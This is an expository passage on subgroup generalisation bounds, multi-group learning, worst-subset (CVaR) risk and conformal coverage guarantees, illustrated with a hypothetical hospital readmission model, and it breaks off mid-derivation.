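# Generalisation bounds for subgroups: uniform convergence of conditional risk and learning across overlapping groups

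## Background: risk, empirical risk and groups

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a predictor's error on new cases can differ from its error on the training examples. Classical bounds apply to the average error over a whole population, while subgroup bounds apply to the error within part of it, such as patients over 65 or loan applicants from one region. A predictor can have a small average error but a large error on a subgroup. A small subgroup also supplies few training examples, which makes the error on it harder to estimate.

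Concern about performance on subgroups came from medical imaging and from research on fairness. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the name hidden stratification to the presence of unrecognised subsets, such as rare variants of a disease, on which a model may fail despite a good aggregate score. One hip-fracture detector they examined caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 cases. A chest X-ray model scored 0.87 for collapsed lung on a standard measure of ranking accuracy (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), but only 0.77 on cases without a chest drain. Patients with a drain have already been treated, so the model did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis would matter most. In fairness research, Rothblum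 and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, started from evidence that standard learning tools perform poorly on some protected demographic groups. More recently, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses the medical problem when developers lack the records that would define the groups.

### Samples, loss and risk

Suppose a hospital network wants to predict which patients will have an adverse outcome, such as an emergency readmission, within 30 days. Each case is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the patient's record and $y$ is 1 if the adverse outcome happens and 0 otherwise. A predictor $h$ maps a record $x$ to a prediction $h(x)$. The theory assumes that the $n$ training pairs are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution, which makes them an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sample. Real hospital data may not fully satisfy this assumption,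 for instance when one patient appears five times.

A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ scores each prediction. Here the loss is bounded, meaning it always lies between 0 and 1. Without a bound, one very rare mistake with a very large loss could dominate the average, and a sample of ordinary size would probably not contain it. The usual choice for yes-or-no predictions is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

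The risk of $h$ is its expected loss on a random case, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the training set:

$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y)], \qquad L_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

With zero-one loss, $L(h)$ is the error rate. For a single predictor fixed before the data are seen, the empirical error rate is close to the true one. If the true error rate is 5% and $n$ is 10,000, the empirical rate has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

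### Choosing a predictor from the data

In practice, the predictor is chosen using the training data. The most natural method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the predictor with the lowest empirical risk. If the choice of predictor is unrestricted, ERM can fail badly. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a predictor that memorises the training set, returning the recorded label for any input in the set and 0 for any other input. Its empirical risk is zero, but if half of all new cases have label 1 and inputs practically never repeat, its risk is one half.

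The remedy is to choose a class $H$ of candidate predictors before seeing the data and run ERM only over $H$. $H$ is also the benchmark class, because we compare the learning algorithm's result with the best predictor in $H$. In the hospital example, let $H$ contain every rule that takes a weighted sum of nine measurements and flags the patient when the sum passes a cutoff.

The realizable setting assumes that some predictor in $H$ makes no errors. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the goal is to find a predictor whose risk exceeds the lowest risk in $H$, $\min_{h \in H} L(h)$, by at most a small $\varepsilon$. The agnostic setting is surely the right one for the hospital data, because no weighted sum of nine measurements can predict every readmission correctly.

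ERM works when the empirical risks of all members of $H$ are accurate at the same time. This property is uniform convergence: with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the sample,

$$|L_n(h) - L(h)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in H.$$

The number $\delta$ is the failure probability, the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Accuracy for each predictor separately would not be enough, since ERM searches through the whole class and tends to land on a predictor whose empirical risk is low partly by luck. Given uniform convergence, the argument for ERM takes one line. Write $\hat h$ for its output and $h^*$ for the best predictor in $H$. Then

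$$L(\hat h) \le L_n(\hat h) + \varepsilon \le L_n(h^*) + \varepsilon \le L(h^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because $\hat h$ has the lowest empirical risk in the class.

Whether a class has this property depends on how flexible it is, and the standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, one class consists of the rules that flag a patient whose blood oxygen is below some threshold $a$. A single patient can be labelled either way, since a high threshold gives a flag and a low one does not. But if two patients have different readings, no threshold flags only the one with the higher reading. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds.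 The weighted sums of nine measurements have VC dimension 10, one more than the number of measurements.

We write $d_H$ for the VC dimension of $H$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain that, for zero-one loss, $H$ has uniform convergence exactly when $d_H$ is finite. A finite class has VC dimension at most $\log_2 |H|$, and many bounds for finite classes use $\log |H|$ in place of $d_H$.

### The standard rates for one population

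In the agnostic setting, ERM returns a predictor $\hat h$ with

$$L(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} L(h) \le C\sqrt{\frac{d_H + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on neither the class nor the distribution. In the realizable setting the error falls much faster:

$$L(\hat h) \le C\,\frac{d_H \ln(n/d_H) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) gives the realizable bound in this form. The agnostic rate is about $\sqrt{d_H/n}$, and the realizable rate is about $d_H/n$, up to a logarithm. If we ignore constants and the $\delta$ term, then with $d_H = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$ the agnostic rate is about 0.03. The realizable rate is 0.001 without the logarithm and 0.007 with it.

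In terms of sample size, an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $d_H/\varepsilon^2$ examples in the agnostic setting and $d_H/\varepsilon$ in the realizable one, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times the data in the agnostic setting and roughly twice the data in the realizable one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the history of these rates. No algorithm that has to work for every distribution can improve on the agnostic rate by more than a constant factor. The logarithm in the realizable rate comes from returning a member of $H$, as ERM does, and algorithms that may return a predictor from outside the class can avoid it.

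Between the two settings lies a whole range. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, built an algorithm whose excess risk is of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^* (d_H + \ln(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{d_H + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}, \qquad L^* = \min_{h \in H} L(h),$$

which matches the known lower bound. When $L^*$ is zero the square root vanishes and the realizable rate remains. When $L^*$ is a sizeable constant the square root dominates. The constant in their proof is in the hundreds of millions, so the result settles how error scales with $n$ and $d_H$ and gives no usable figure for a hospital with 10,000 records. Most bounds in this field call for the same reading, if seldom to that degree.

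### Measuring risk inside a group

A group $g$ is a subset of the input space, so the record $x$ alone determines whether a case belongs to it. Groups may overlap. As in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021), $g(x) = 1$ when $x$ lies in the group and $g(x) = 0$ otherwise. The group probability $P(g)$ is the chance that a random case falls in $g$. The group sample count $n_g$ is the number of training examples in $g$, and its expected value is $nP(g)$.

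The conditional risk is the expected loss on members of the group, and its empirical version is the average loss on the training examples from the group:

$$L(h \mid g) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y) \mid x \in g], \qquad L_n(h \mid g) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

The empirical version exists only if $n_g$ is at least 1. The mass-weighted risk is the part of the overall risk that the group contributes, and it too has an empirical version:

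$$P(g)\,L(h \mid g) = \mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\ell(h(x), y)], \qquad \frac{n_g}{n}\,L_n(h \mid g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

Averages over all $n$ examples estimate the mass-weighted risk. Averages over only $n_g$ examples estimate the conditional risk, and $n_g$ is itself random.

The hypothetical hospital network has 10,000 training records and monitors three groups: older patients, patients of one clinic, and the intersection of the two, older patients at that clinic. Its model $h$ comes from $H$ and has an overall error rate of 5%.

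| Group | $P(g)$ | Expected $n_g$ | $L(h \mid g)$ | $P(g)L(h \mid g)$ | Lowest conditional risk in $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1.00 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Older patients | 0.30 | 3,000 | 0.07 | 0.021 | 0.06 |
| One clinic | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.07 |
| Older patients at that clinic | 0.02 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.12 |

The model is wrong about nearly a third of the older patients at the clinic, yet they account for only 0.006 of the overall risk of 0.05, or 60 of the 500 expected errors among 10,000 new patients. Adding the mass-weighted risks of overlapping groups counts some errors more than once. Here, an error on an older patient at the clinic counts towards all three groups. Together the three groups contribute $0.021 + 0.010 - 0.006 = 0.025$, half of the overall risk.

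Mass-weighted and conditional group risk differ only by the factor $P(g)$, but that factor matters a great deal for small groups. If the older clinic patients have probability 0.02 and an analyst knows their mass-weighted risk to within 0.01, dividing by 0.02 gives their conditional risk only to within 0.5, which is useless. Published results come in both forms, so two bounds with the same $\varepsilon$ can give very different guarantees for such a group. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, bounds excess risk weighted by the group's probability. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, prove a mass-weighted bound and then divide by $P(g)$, which puts $nP(g)$ in the denominator where the mass-weighted bound had $n$. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for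 fast rates in multi-group learning*, call $nP(g)$ the effective sample size.

### The multi-group objective

What should one ask of a predictor when many groups matter? Equal error on every group is one answer, but some groups are harder to predict than others, and making predictions worse for the easy ones would satisfy it. Multi-group learning compares each group with what is achievable for that group. Avrim Blum and Thodoris Lykouris had studied a version in which cases arrive one at a time, as Hsu (2023) recounts in *Algorithms for multi-group learning*. Rothblum and Yona formalised the objective for a fixed training set, and for a wider range of losses than the averages used here. Given a family $G$ of groups, the task is to find a single predictor $f$ such that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

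$$L(f \mid g) \le \inf_{h \in H} L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ with } P(g) \ge \gamma.$$

The infimum is the lowest conditional risk that members of $H$ reach or approach on $g$. The difference between $L(f \mid g)$ and this infimum is the excess conditional risk of $f$ on $g$. For the hospital's model it is 0.002 on all patients, 0.01 on older patients, 0.03 at the clinic and 0.18 on older patients at the clinic. The model is an excellent solution to the ordinary agnostic problem, but it fails to solve the multi-group problem for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.18, provided $\gamma$ is at most 0.02.

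The order of the terms in the formula matters because the same $f$ must serve every group, while the comparison predictor may change from group to group. A rule that suits the clinic's older patients may do badly on its younger ones. Sometimes no member of $H$ meets the requirement, so $f$ is allowed to come from outside $H$. If $G$ contains only the whole population, the formula reduces to ordinary agnostic learning.

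The threshold $\gamma$ is the smallest group probability under consideration. It is needed because a sample with very few members of a group provides almost no information about that group. For example, a group with probability one in a million will most likely have no members among 10,000 records. The flexibility of $G$ matters as well as that of $H$, because with more groups there are more chances for the sample to misrepresent one of them. We write $d_G$ for the VC dimension of $G$.

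The objective only limits how much worse a predictor does on each group than the best rule in $H$, so its error can still be large. A predictor that met the objective with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ could be wrong for 14% of the older patients at the clinic, because the best rule in $H$ is wrong for 12% of them. Rothblum and Yona point out that someone who wanted to discriminate against a particular group could choose an $H$ that contains only bad predictors for that group.

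Two variations change what a bound must guarantee. In the group-realizable setting, each group has a predictor in $H$ that makes no error on it, and this predictor may differ between groups. This is weaker than ordinary realizability, which requires one predictor to be right everywhere. Under oblivious group choice, the group used for evaluation is fixed before the training data are drawn, even if the learning algorithm is not told which group it is. A bound then has to hold with probability $1 - \delta$ for each group separately. If an auditor instead picks the worst-performing group after seeing the trained model, the bound has to hold for every group in $G$ simultaneously.

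## What a bound on overall risk says about one group

Every group $g$ splits the population in two, and the overall risk is the average of the conditional risks on the two parts, weighted by their probabilities:

$$L(h) = P(g)\,L(h \mid g) + (1 - P(g))\,L(h \mid \text{not } g).$$

A bound on $L(h)$ limits this sum. How much it limits $L(h \mid g)$ depends on the group's size and on whether the bound applies to the risk itself or to its excess over the risk of the best predictor in $H$.

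### Dividing by the group's probability

Losses are never negative, so the second term is at least zero. Dropping it and dividing by $P(g)$ gives

$$L(h \mid g) \le \frac{L(h)}{P(g)}.$$

The hospital's model has an overall risk of 0.05. For older patients, who make up 30% of the population, the inequality limits the conditional risk to 0.17, and the true value is 0.07. For the clinic's patients, the limit is 0.5 and the true value is 0.10. For older patients at that clinic, the limit is 2.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The inequality is informative only for groups with probability greater than the overall risk.

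This inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions. Take a group of probability 0.02 and a predictor that is wrong on every member of the group and right on everyone else. Its overall error is 2% and its error on the group is 100%, which is the most the inequality allows. To guarantee an error of at most 10% on a group of this size from the overall error alone, the overall error would have to be 0.2% or less. The bound is much tighter for the other 98% of the population, where an overall error of 5% guarantees an error below 5.2%.

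Hidden stratification can arise this way. Tosh and Hsu note that if aggressive lung cancers are rarer than other kinds, a learning algorithm may reach a higher overall accuracy by concentrating its errors on them.

In the realizable setting, dividing the bound on overall risk by $P(g)$ gives a fairly good bound for the group. ERM has an overall risk of about $d_H/n$, up to a logarithm, so its conditional risk on $g$ is at most about $d_H/(nP(g))$. This is roughly the rate that ERM would reach by training only on the group's examples. The bound also holds for every group at once, however many there are, because each group's bound follows from the same bound on overall risk.

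### Why excess risk does not divide

In the agnostic setting, the theorems bound the excess of $L(h)$ over the lowest risk in $H$. Dividing this excess by $P(g)$ does not in general bound the excess conditional risk. The hospital's model is a counterexample, with an overall excess of 0.002.

| Group | $P(g)$ | Overall excess divided by $P(g)$ | Actual excess conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
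| One clinic | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Older patients at that clinic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The actual excess is above the supposed limit in all three groups. To see why, let $h_g$ be a predictor in $H$ with the lowest conditional risk on $g$. Writing out the decomposition for $h$ and for $h_g$ and subtracting one from the other gives

$$P(g)\big[L(h \mid g) - L(h_g \mid g)\big] = \big[L(h) - L(h_g)\big] + (1 - P(g))\big[L(h_g \mid \text{not } g) - L(h \mid \text{not } g)\big].$$

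The left side is the excess of $h$ on the group, weighted by the group's probability. The first bracket on the right is at most the overall excess of $h$, because the overall risk of $h_g$ is no lower than that of the best predictor in $H$. The last bracket is the advantage of $h$ over $h_g$ outside the group, and it can be large. A gain outside $g$ can therefore cancel a loss inside it in the overall excess.

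Among 10,000 new patients at the clinic, the model makes 60 errors on the older patients and $h_g$ would make 24, which is 36 fewer. But no predictor in $H$ has an overall risk below 0.048, so $h_g$ would make at least 480 errors in total, at least 456 of them outside the group. The model makes 440 errors there, so at least 16 extra errors outside the group would offset part of the saving within it.

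The division is valid if some predictor in $H$ is the best in the class both on $g$ and outside it. Measured against that predictor, the overall excess is a sum of two non-negative terms, so the term for $g$ is at most the overall excess. The realizable setting is a special case. Classes used in practice that are small compared with the problem will often fail this condition, because a simple rule that fits one part of the population has little flexibility left to fit the rest.

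The division is also valid for a bound on mass-weighted excess risk, such as the one that Okoroafor proves for the learned predictor $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,(\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(h(x), y))\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and } h \in H.$$

The factor $g(x)$ is zero outside the group, so performance there cannot offset a loss inside it. Dividing by $P(g)$ then bounds the excess conditional risk by $\varepsilon/\gamma$ on every group of probability at least $\gamma$.

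### How pooled data favour the majority

The cancellation can be total. Suppose one clinic, with a tenth of the network's patients, records severity scores on a reversed scale, so a high score means mild illness there and severe illness everywhere else. Let $H$ contain only two rules, "flag high scores" and "flag low scores". Suppose the first rule is right for every patient outside the clinic and wrong for every patient in it, and the second is the opposite.

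| Rule | Risk at the clinic | Risk elsewhere | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag high scores | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Flag low scores | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

ERM on the pooled data returns "flag high scores" whenever fewer than half of the training examples come from the clinic. With 100 examples, the chance of any other outcome is below one in a trillion, and with infinite data it is zero. The chosen rule has zero overall excess risk, but its excess conditional risk at the clinic is 1, the largest possible value.

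Rothblum and Yona motivate the multi-group objective with a similar case that has linear classifiers, a small group and a large group. The large group's classifier can satisfy the ordinary agnostic objective but not the multi-group one.

Reweighting the data does not help here. If each clinic patient counts more than nine times as much as each other patient, ERM switches to "flag low scores" and is wrong about the other 90% of patients. A predictor outside $H$ that flags low scores at the clinic and high scores elsewhere does work. Rothblum and Yona point out that one can always combine the groups' best classifiers in this way when the groups are disjoint; when groups overlap, their best classifiers may disagree about the same patient. Enlarging $H$ with rules that take the clinic into account also works, because the class then contains a perfect rule and pooled ERM finds it. However, $d_H$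 may grow, and someone has to know that the clinic matters.

High error on a group $g$ can therefore arise in two ways that call for different responses. The first is poor estimation, which occurs when $n_g$, the number of training examples in $g$, is small. If the true conditional risk is 0.30, the empirical risk of a fixed predictor on $g$ has a standard deviation of 0.032 when $n_g = 200$ and 0.010 when $n_g = 2{,}000$. More data fixes this problem, at a rate that depends on $n_g$.

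The other problem is selecting the wrong predictor, which more data does not fix. About 1,000 of the 10,000 training records come from the clinic with the reversed scale, and "flag high scores" is wrong on all of them. The analyst knows the rule's risk at the clinic almost exactly, but ERM still returns the rule because it minimises the average risk. A million records would only make that choice more certain. To tell the two problems apart, an analyst can train a second predictor from $H$ on the group's examples alone and compare both predictors on held-out members of the group. If the second is clearly better, the problem is selection. If there are too few held-out members to tell, estimation is a problem, whether or not selection is too.

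### When every large subset counts as a group

So far the groups have been fixed in advance. A more cautious analyst might want protection for groups that nobody has thought of, and ask for low conditional risk on every subset $A$ of the input space with probability at least some share $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ takes the role of $\gamma$, and $G$ contains all subsets. The relevant quantity is the worst-subset risk

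$$W_\alpha(h) = \sup_{A:\, P(A) \ge \alpha} L(h \mid A).$$

Suppose first that each input has only one possible label, so that $x$ determines the loss. The average loss over $A$ is highest when $A$ contains the inputs on which $h$ has the highest losses, up to a total probability of $\alpha$, because adding more inputs can only lower the average or leave it unchanged. The worst-subset risk is therefore the mean of the worst $\alpha$ share of losses, which in finance is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that the two names refer to the same quantity. They also proved that the worst conditional expectation over events of probability above $\alpha$ never exceeds expected shortfall, and equals it when the losses have a continuous distribution.

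A standard formula for CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(h) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(h(x), y) - \eta)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. It yields a quick proof that no subset does worse. For any threshold $\eta$ and any $A$ with $P(A) \ge \alpha$,

$$L(h \mid A) \le \eta + \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(h(x), y) - \eta)_+ \mid x \in A\big] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(h(x), y) - \eta)_+\big].$$

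The second step extends the average from $A$ to the whole population, which adds only non-negative terms, and uses $P(A) \ge \alpha$. The best $\eta$ is the loss level that separates the worst $\alpha$ share from the rest, as Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) recall in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*.

For zero-one loss the answer is very simple. Let $e$ be the overall error rate. If $e \ge \alpha$, one can choose a subset that consists entirely of errors, and the worst-subset risk is 1. If $e < \alpha$, the worst subset contains all the errors and enough correct cases to reach probability $\alpha$, so its risk is $e/\alpha$. Together,

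$$W_\alpha(h) = \min\left(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

A model with 5% error thus has a worst-subset risk of 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and 1 at $\alpha = 0.05$. The inequality $L(h \mid g) \le L(h)/P(g)$ still applies, but some subset now always attains the bound.

Since the worst-subset risk, $\min(1, e/\alpha)$, never decreases as the overall error $e$ grows, a classifier with the lowest overall error also has the lowest worst-subset risk. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved this for deterministic classifiers in *Boosted CVaR Classification* and concluded that minimising the CVaR of the zero-one loss offers no improvement on ERM. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) had already reached a similar conclusion about training against the worst distribution near the training distribution. Such training may make a classifier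 robust in the smooth loss that replaces the zero-one loss during optimisation, but not necessarily in its error rate.

The formula does not apply to randomised predictors. Zhai and colleagues consider five classifiers, each 90% accurate, such that at least four are right on every example. Each alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. A predictor that picks one of the five at random each time still has an average accuracy of 90%, but it spreads the errors more evenly across examples. It is wrong with probability at most 0.2 on any example, so its CVaR is 0.2.

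Whether that is an improvement depends on the case. With the reversed scale and $\alpha = 0.1$, both rules have a worst-subset risk of 1. The best random mixture is a fair coin toss between them, which has a risk of 0.5 on every subset. An analyst who minimised worst-subset risk over such mixtures would accept 50% error for everyone to avoid 100% error for a tenth of the patients. The coin toss fails the multi-group objective, since each part of the population has a perfect rule in $H$.

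If the input does not determine the label, $\min(1, e/\alpha)$ is only an upper bound. A group is a set of inputs, so it cannot include the patients the model gets wrong and exclude others with identical records. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, showed that the worst risk over subpopulations of inputs is the CVaR of the expected loss given $x$, which averages out the randomness in $y$. If the model has a 5% chance of error whatever a patient's record contains, every subset of inputs has a conditional risk of 0.05, although the worst 5% of the individual losses all equal 1.

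A smaller correction applies when single inputs have positive probability, because a subset cannot contain part of an input. Acerbi and Tasche give an example with three possible states. If we set the probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, with a loss of 1 in the first state only and $\alpha = 0.15$, the CVaR is $0.1/0.15$, or about 0.67. The worst subset has to include a second whole state, so its average loss is only 0.5. Duchi et al. and Li et al. avoid the problem by letting a subpopulation contain a fraction of the people with a given record.

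Limiting the attributes that may define a subpopulation can make the worst case less severe. Li and colleagues let the analyst choose these attributes, from a single variable up to the full record and label together, which is the most conservative choice. In data on warfarin, a blood thinner, they wanted good performance for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, so they set $\alpha$, the minimum subpopulation share, to 0.05. They also propose fixing the highest acceptable loss and finding the smallest $\alpha$ that meets it. If any subset can be a subpopulation and the highest acceptable error is 20%, a model with 5% overall error is guaranteed to meet that limit only on subsets that hold at least a quarter of the population.

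The worst-subset risk is also hard to estimate when there are many attributes. It depends on the expected loss at each combination of attributes, but the data contain only individual losses, and most combinations appear once or never. Li and colleagues put the convergence rate of Duchi and colleagues' training method at about $n^{-1/9}$ with nine attributes. Ignoring constants, that is still 0.36 at $n = 10{,}000$.

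*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) raised the same objection to demanding fairness for every subgroup. It observes that any imperfect classifier can be called unfair to the people it misclassified, if one may define that group after seeing the errors. The paper calls this overfitting a fairness constraint. The family of all subsets has infinite VC dimension, so no finite sample is large enough for uniform convergence over it. If the groups come from a family of bounded VC dimension, a large enough dataset makes the statistical problem tractable.

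A useful guarantee therefore needs a restricted family $G$, chosen before anyone looks at the errors. A simple example is a finite list of subgroups. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to such a list instead of to individual losses. With ten equally weighted subgroups and $\alpha = 0.2$, this gives the average risk of the two worst subgroups. The bound becomes looser as the subgroups' sample counts shrink, but it does not have to cover subsets outside the list.

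### The same obstacle for prediction sets

Another kind of guarantee also requires a restriction on the groups. Instead of a single value, a method may predict a set $C(x)$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with high probability. For example, a doctor might tell a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for building such sets, can guarantee 95% coverage on average for any distribution of the data. But *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that the predicted range might be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that coverage among older patients is high enough to compensate.

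Ideally, coverage would be 95% at every $x$. Barber and colleagues cite earlier proofs that any method achieving this for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every $x$ that individually has probability zero. More recently, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derived limits on coverage at a single $x$ by translating the length of a prediction set into the power of a statistical test.

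Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker demand would help. Let $\beta$ be the permitted rate of misses, and require

$$\Pr\big(y \in C(x) \mid x \in A\big) \ge 1 - \beta \quad \text{for every distribution and every } A \text{ with } P(A) \ge \alpha.$$

The probability here includes the draw of the training data. One solution is to keep the overall rate of misses to at most $\alpha\beta$. The rate on any such $A$ is then at most $\alpha\beta/\alpha = \beta$, by the same division as for non-negative losses. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this means using 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones.

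Their main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better. Let $\Lambda(1 - t)$ be the shortest average length of prediction sets with overall coverage $1 - t$, for someone who knows the true distribution. If no single $x$ has positive probability, then every method that meets the requirement satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{length of } C(x)\big] \ge \inf_{0 \le c \le 1} \frac{1 - \beta}{1 - c\beta}\,\Lambda(1 - c\alpha\beta).$$

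At $c = 1$ the right side is the length of the immediate solution, $\Lambda(1 - \alpha\beta)$. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to a method that uses wider sets but returns the empty set at random, just often enough to bring coverage down to $1 - \beta$. This is no more informative than the immediate solution. At $c = 0$, the method returns the whole number line with probability $1 - \beta$ and the empty set otherwise, which meets the requirement but gives the patient no information.

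How much longer the interval becomes depends on the data. If outcomes vary around a known mean with normally distributed noise of constant variance, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% lengthens the interval from 3.9 to 5.6 standard deviations, or by 43%. A hospital might accept that increase. With heavier tails the increase can be much larger, and if the noise is unbounded, the length grows without bound as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The underlying difficulty is that, without some assumption of smoothness, a finite sample cannot rule out that outcomes behave quite differently in a region it missed.

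As with risk, the solution is to restrict the family of subsets. Barber and colleagues give a method that holds out part of the data and measures how far a fitted model's predictions are from the held-out outcomes. For each group with enough held-out examples, it computes the margin needed for the desired coverage. A new patient's interval uses the widest margin among the groups that contain the patient. This achieves the required coverage for any family $G$, but the intervals may be very wide if the family is rich.

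Barber and colleagues show that the usefulness of the intervals depends largely on $d_G$. If $d_G$ is much smaller than $\alpha n/\log^2 n$, the margins are close to those that an analyst who knew the distribution would choose for the same fitted model and groups. If $G$ can label almost every set of $2n + 2$ points in every possible way, the lower bound for arbitrary subsets applies again, under a slightly stronger coverage requirement that allows some dependence between examples. For the hospital's 10,000 records and $\alpha = 0.02$, $\alpha n/\log^2 n$ is only about 2.4, ignoring constants, so the favourable result is of little use for groups as small as the clinic's older patients unless the family is extremely simple. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès later constructed prediction sets that guarantee coverage on each group in a specified collection, at any sample size and even when the groups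 overlap (*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, 2023).

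## Uniform convergence of conditional risk over many groups

Given a family $G$ of groups, an analyst has to estimate from one sample the conditional risk $L(h \mid g)$ of every predictor $h$ in $H$ on every group $g$ in $G$. The natural estimate is the empirical conditional risk $L_n(h \mid g)$. For one predictor and one group, its error is about $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. The same rate holds for all predictors and groups at once, up to a factor for the complexity of $H$ and $G$, but the most obvious proof gives a much worse rate for small groups.

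### One group, then a list of groups

Suppose $h$ and $g$ are fixed before the data arrive. Given which of the $n$ examples fall in $g$, those examples are independent draws from the group's own population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded variables, then gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|L_n(h \mid g) - L(h \mid g)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2 n_g}}.$$

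The count $n_g$ is random, but the inequality holds for each value it can take, so it also holds overall. With 200 older patients from the clinic and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.096.

If the predictor was trained on the same data, the bound has to hold for every predictor in $H$. A single group's examples are an ordinary sample from its population, so the classical theory applies with $n_g$ in place of $n$, and the error is of order $\sqrt{(d_H + \ln(1/\delta))/n_g}$. The family $G$ does not appear, because under oblivious group choice the bound only has to hold for one group. Ardeshir and colleagues prove such a bound for the group-realizable setting, along with one that holds for all groups at once and has an extra term for $d_G$. Their single-group bound also replaces $d_H$ with the VC dimension of $H$ restricted to $g$, which can be smaller. If three of the hospital's nine measurements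 never vary within a group, the weighted sums have VC dimension 7 there instead of 10.

For a finite list of groups and a finite $H$, a union bound is enough. If each pair of a predictor and a group fails with probability at most $\delta/(|H||G|)$, the chance that any pair fails is at most $\delta$. Hence, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|L_n(h \mid g) - L(h \mid g)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H||G|/\delta)}{2 n_g}} \quad \text{for every } h \in H \text{ and } g \in G.$$

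The margin grows slowly with the number of groups, because that number appears only inside a logarithm. Suppose the hospital tests its finished model, so that $H$ contains one predictor, on fresh records that include 200 from older patients at the clinic. The margin for this group is 0.096 if it is the only group of interest, 0.109 if there are three groups, and 0.163 if there are 1,000.

Many useful families are infinite, though. For example, the family of groups "patients older than $a$ with a body mass index below $b$" has a group for every pair $(a, b)$, but its VC dimension is only 2. A family of VC dimension $d_G$ can pick out at most $(n+1)^{d_G}$ different subsets of $n$ examples. These subsets depend on the sample, so we cannot directly take a union bound over them. If an analyst sets $a$ and $b$ after looking at the records, the examples in the resulting group are no longer independent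 draws from that group's population, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them.

### Dividing one estimate by another

One way around this problem is to avoid conditioning on the group. The empirical conditional risk is the empirical mass-weighted risk divided by the group's share of the sample, $n_g/n$. Both are averages over all $n$ examples, so classical uniform convergence applies to them. With high probability, all of these averages are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values, where $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $d$ measures the joint complexity of $H$ and $G$.

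Write $a$ for the true mass-weighted risk and $b$ for $P(g)$, with $a_n$ and $b_n$ for their empirical versions. Then

$$\frac{a_n}{b_n} - \frac{a}{b} = \frac{a_n - a}{b} + \frac{a_n}{b_n}\cdot\frac{b - b_n}{b}.$$

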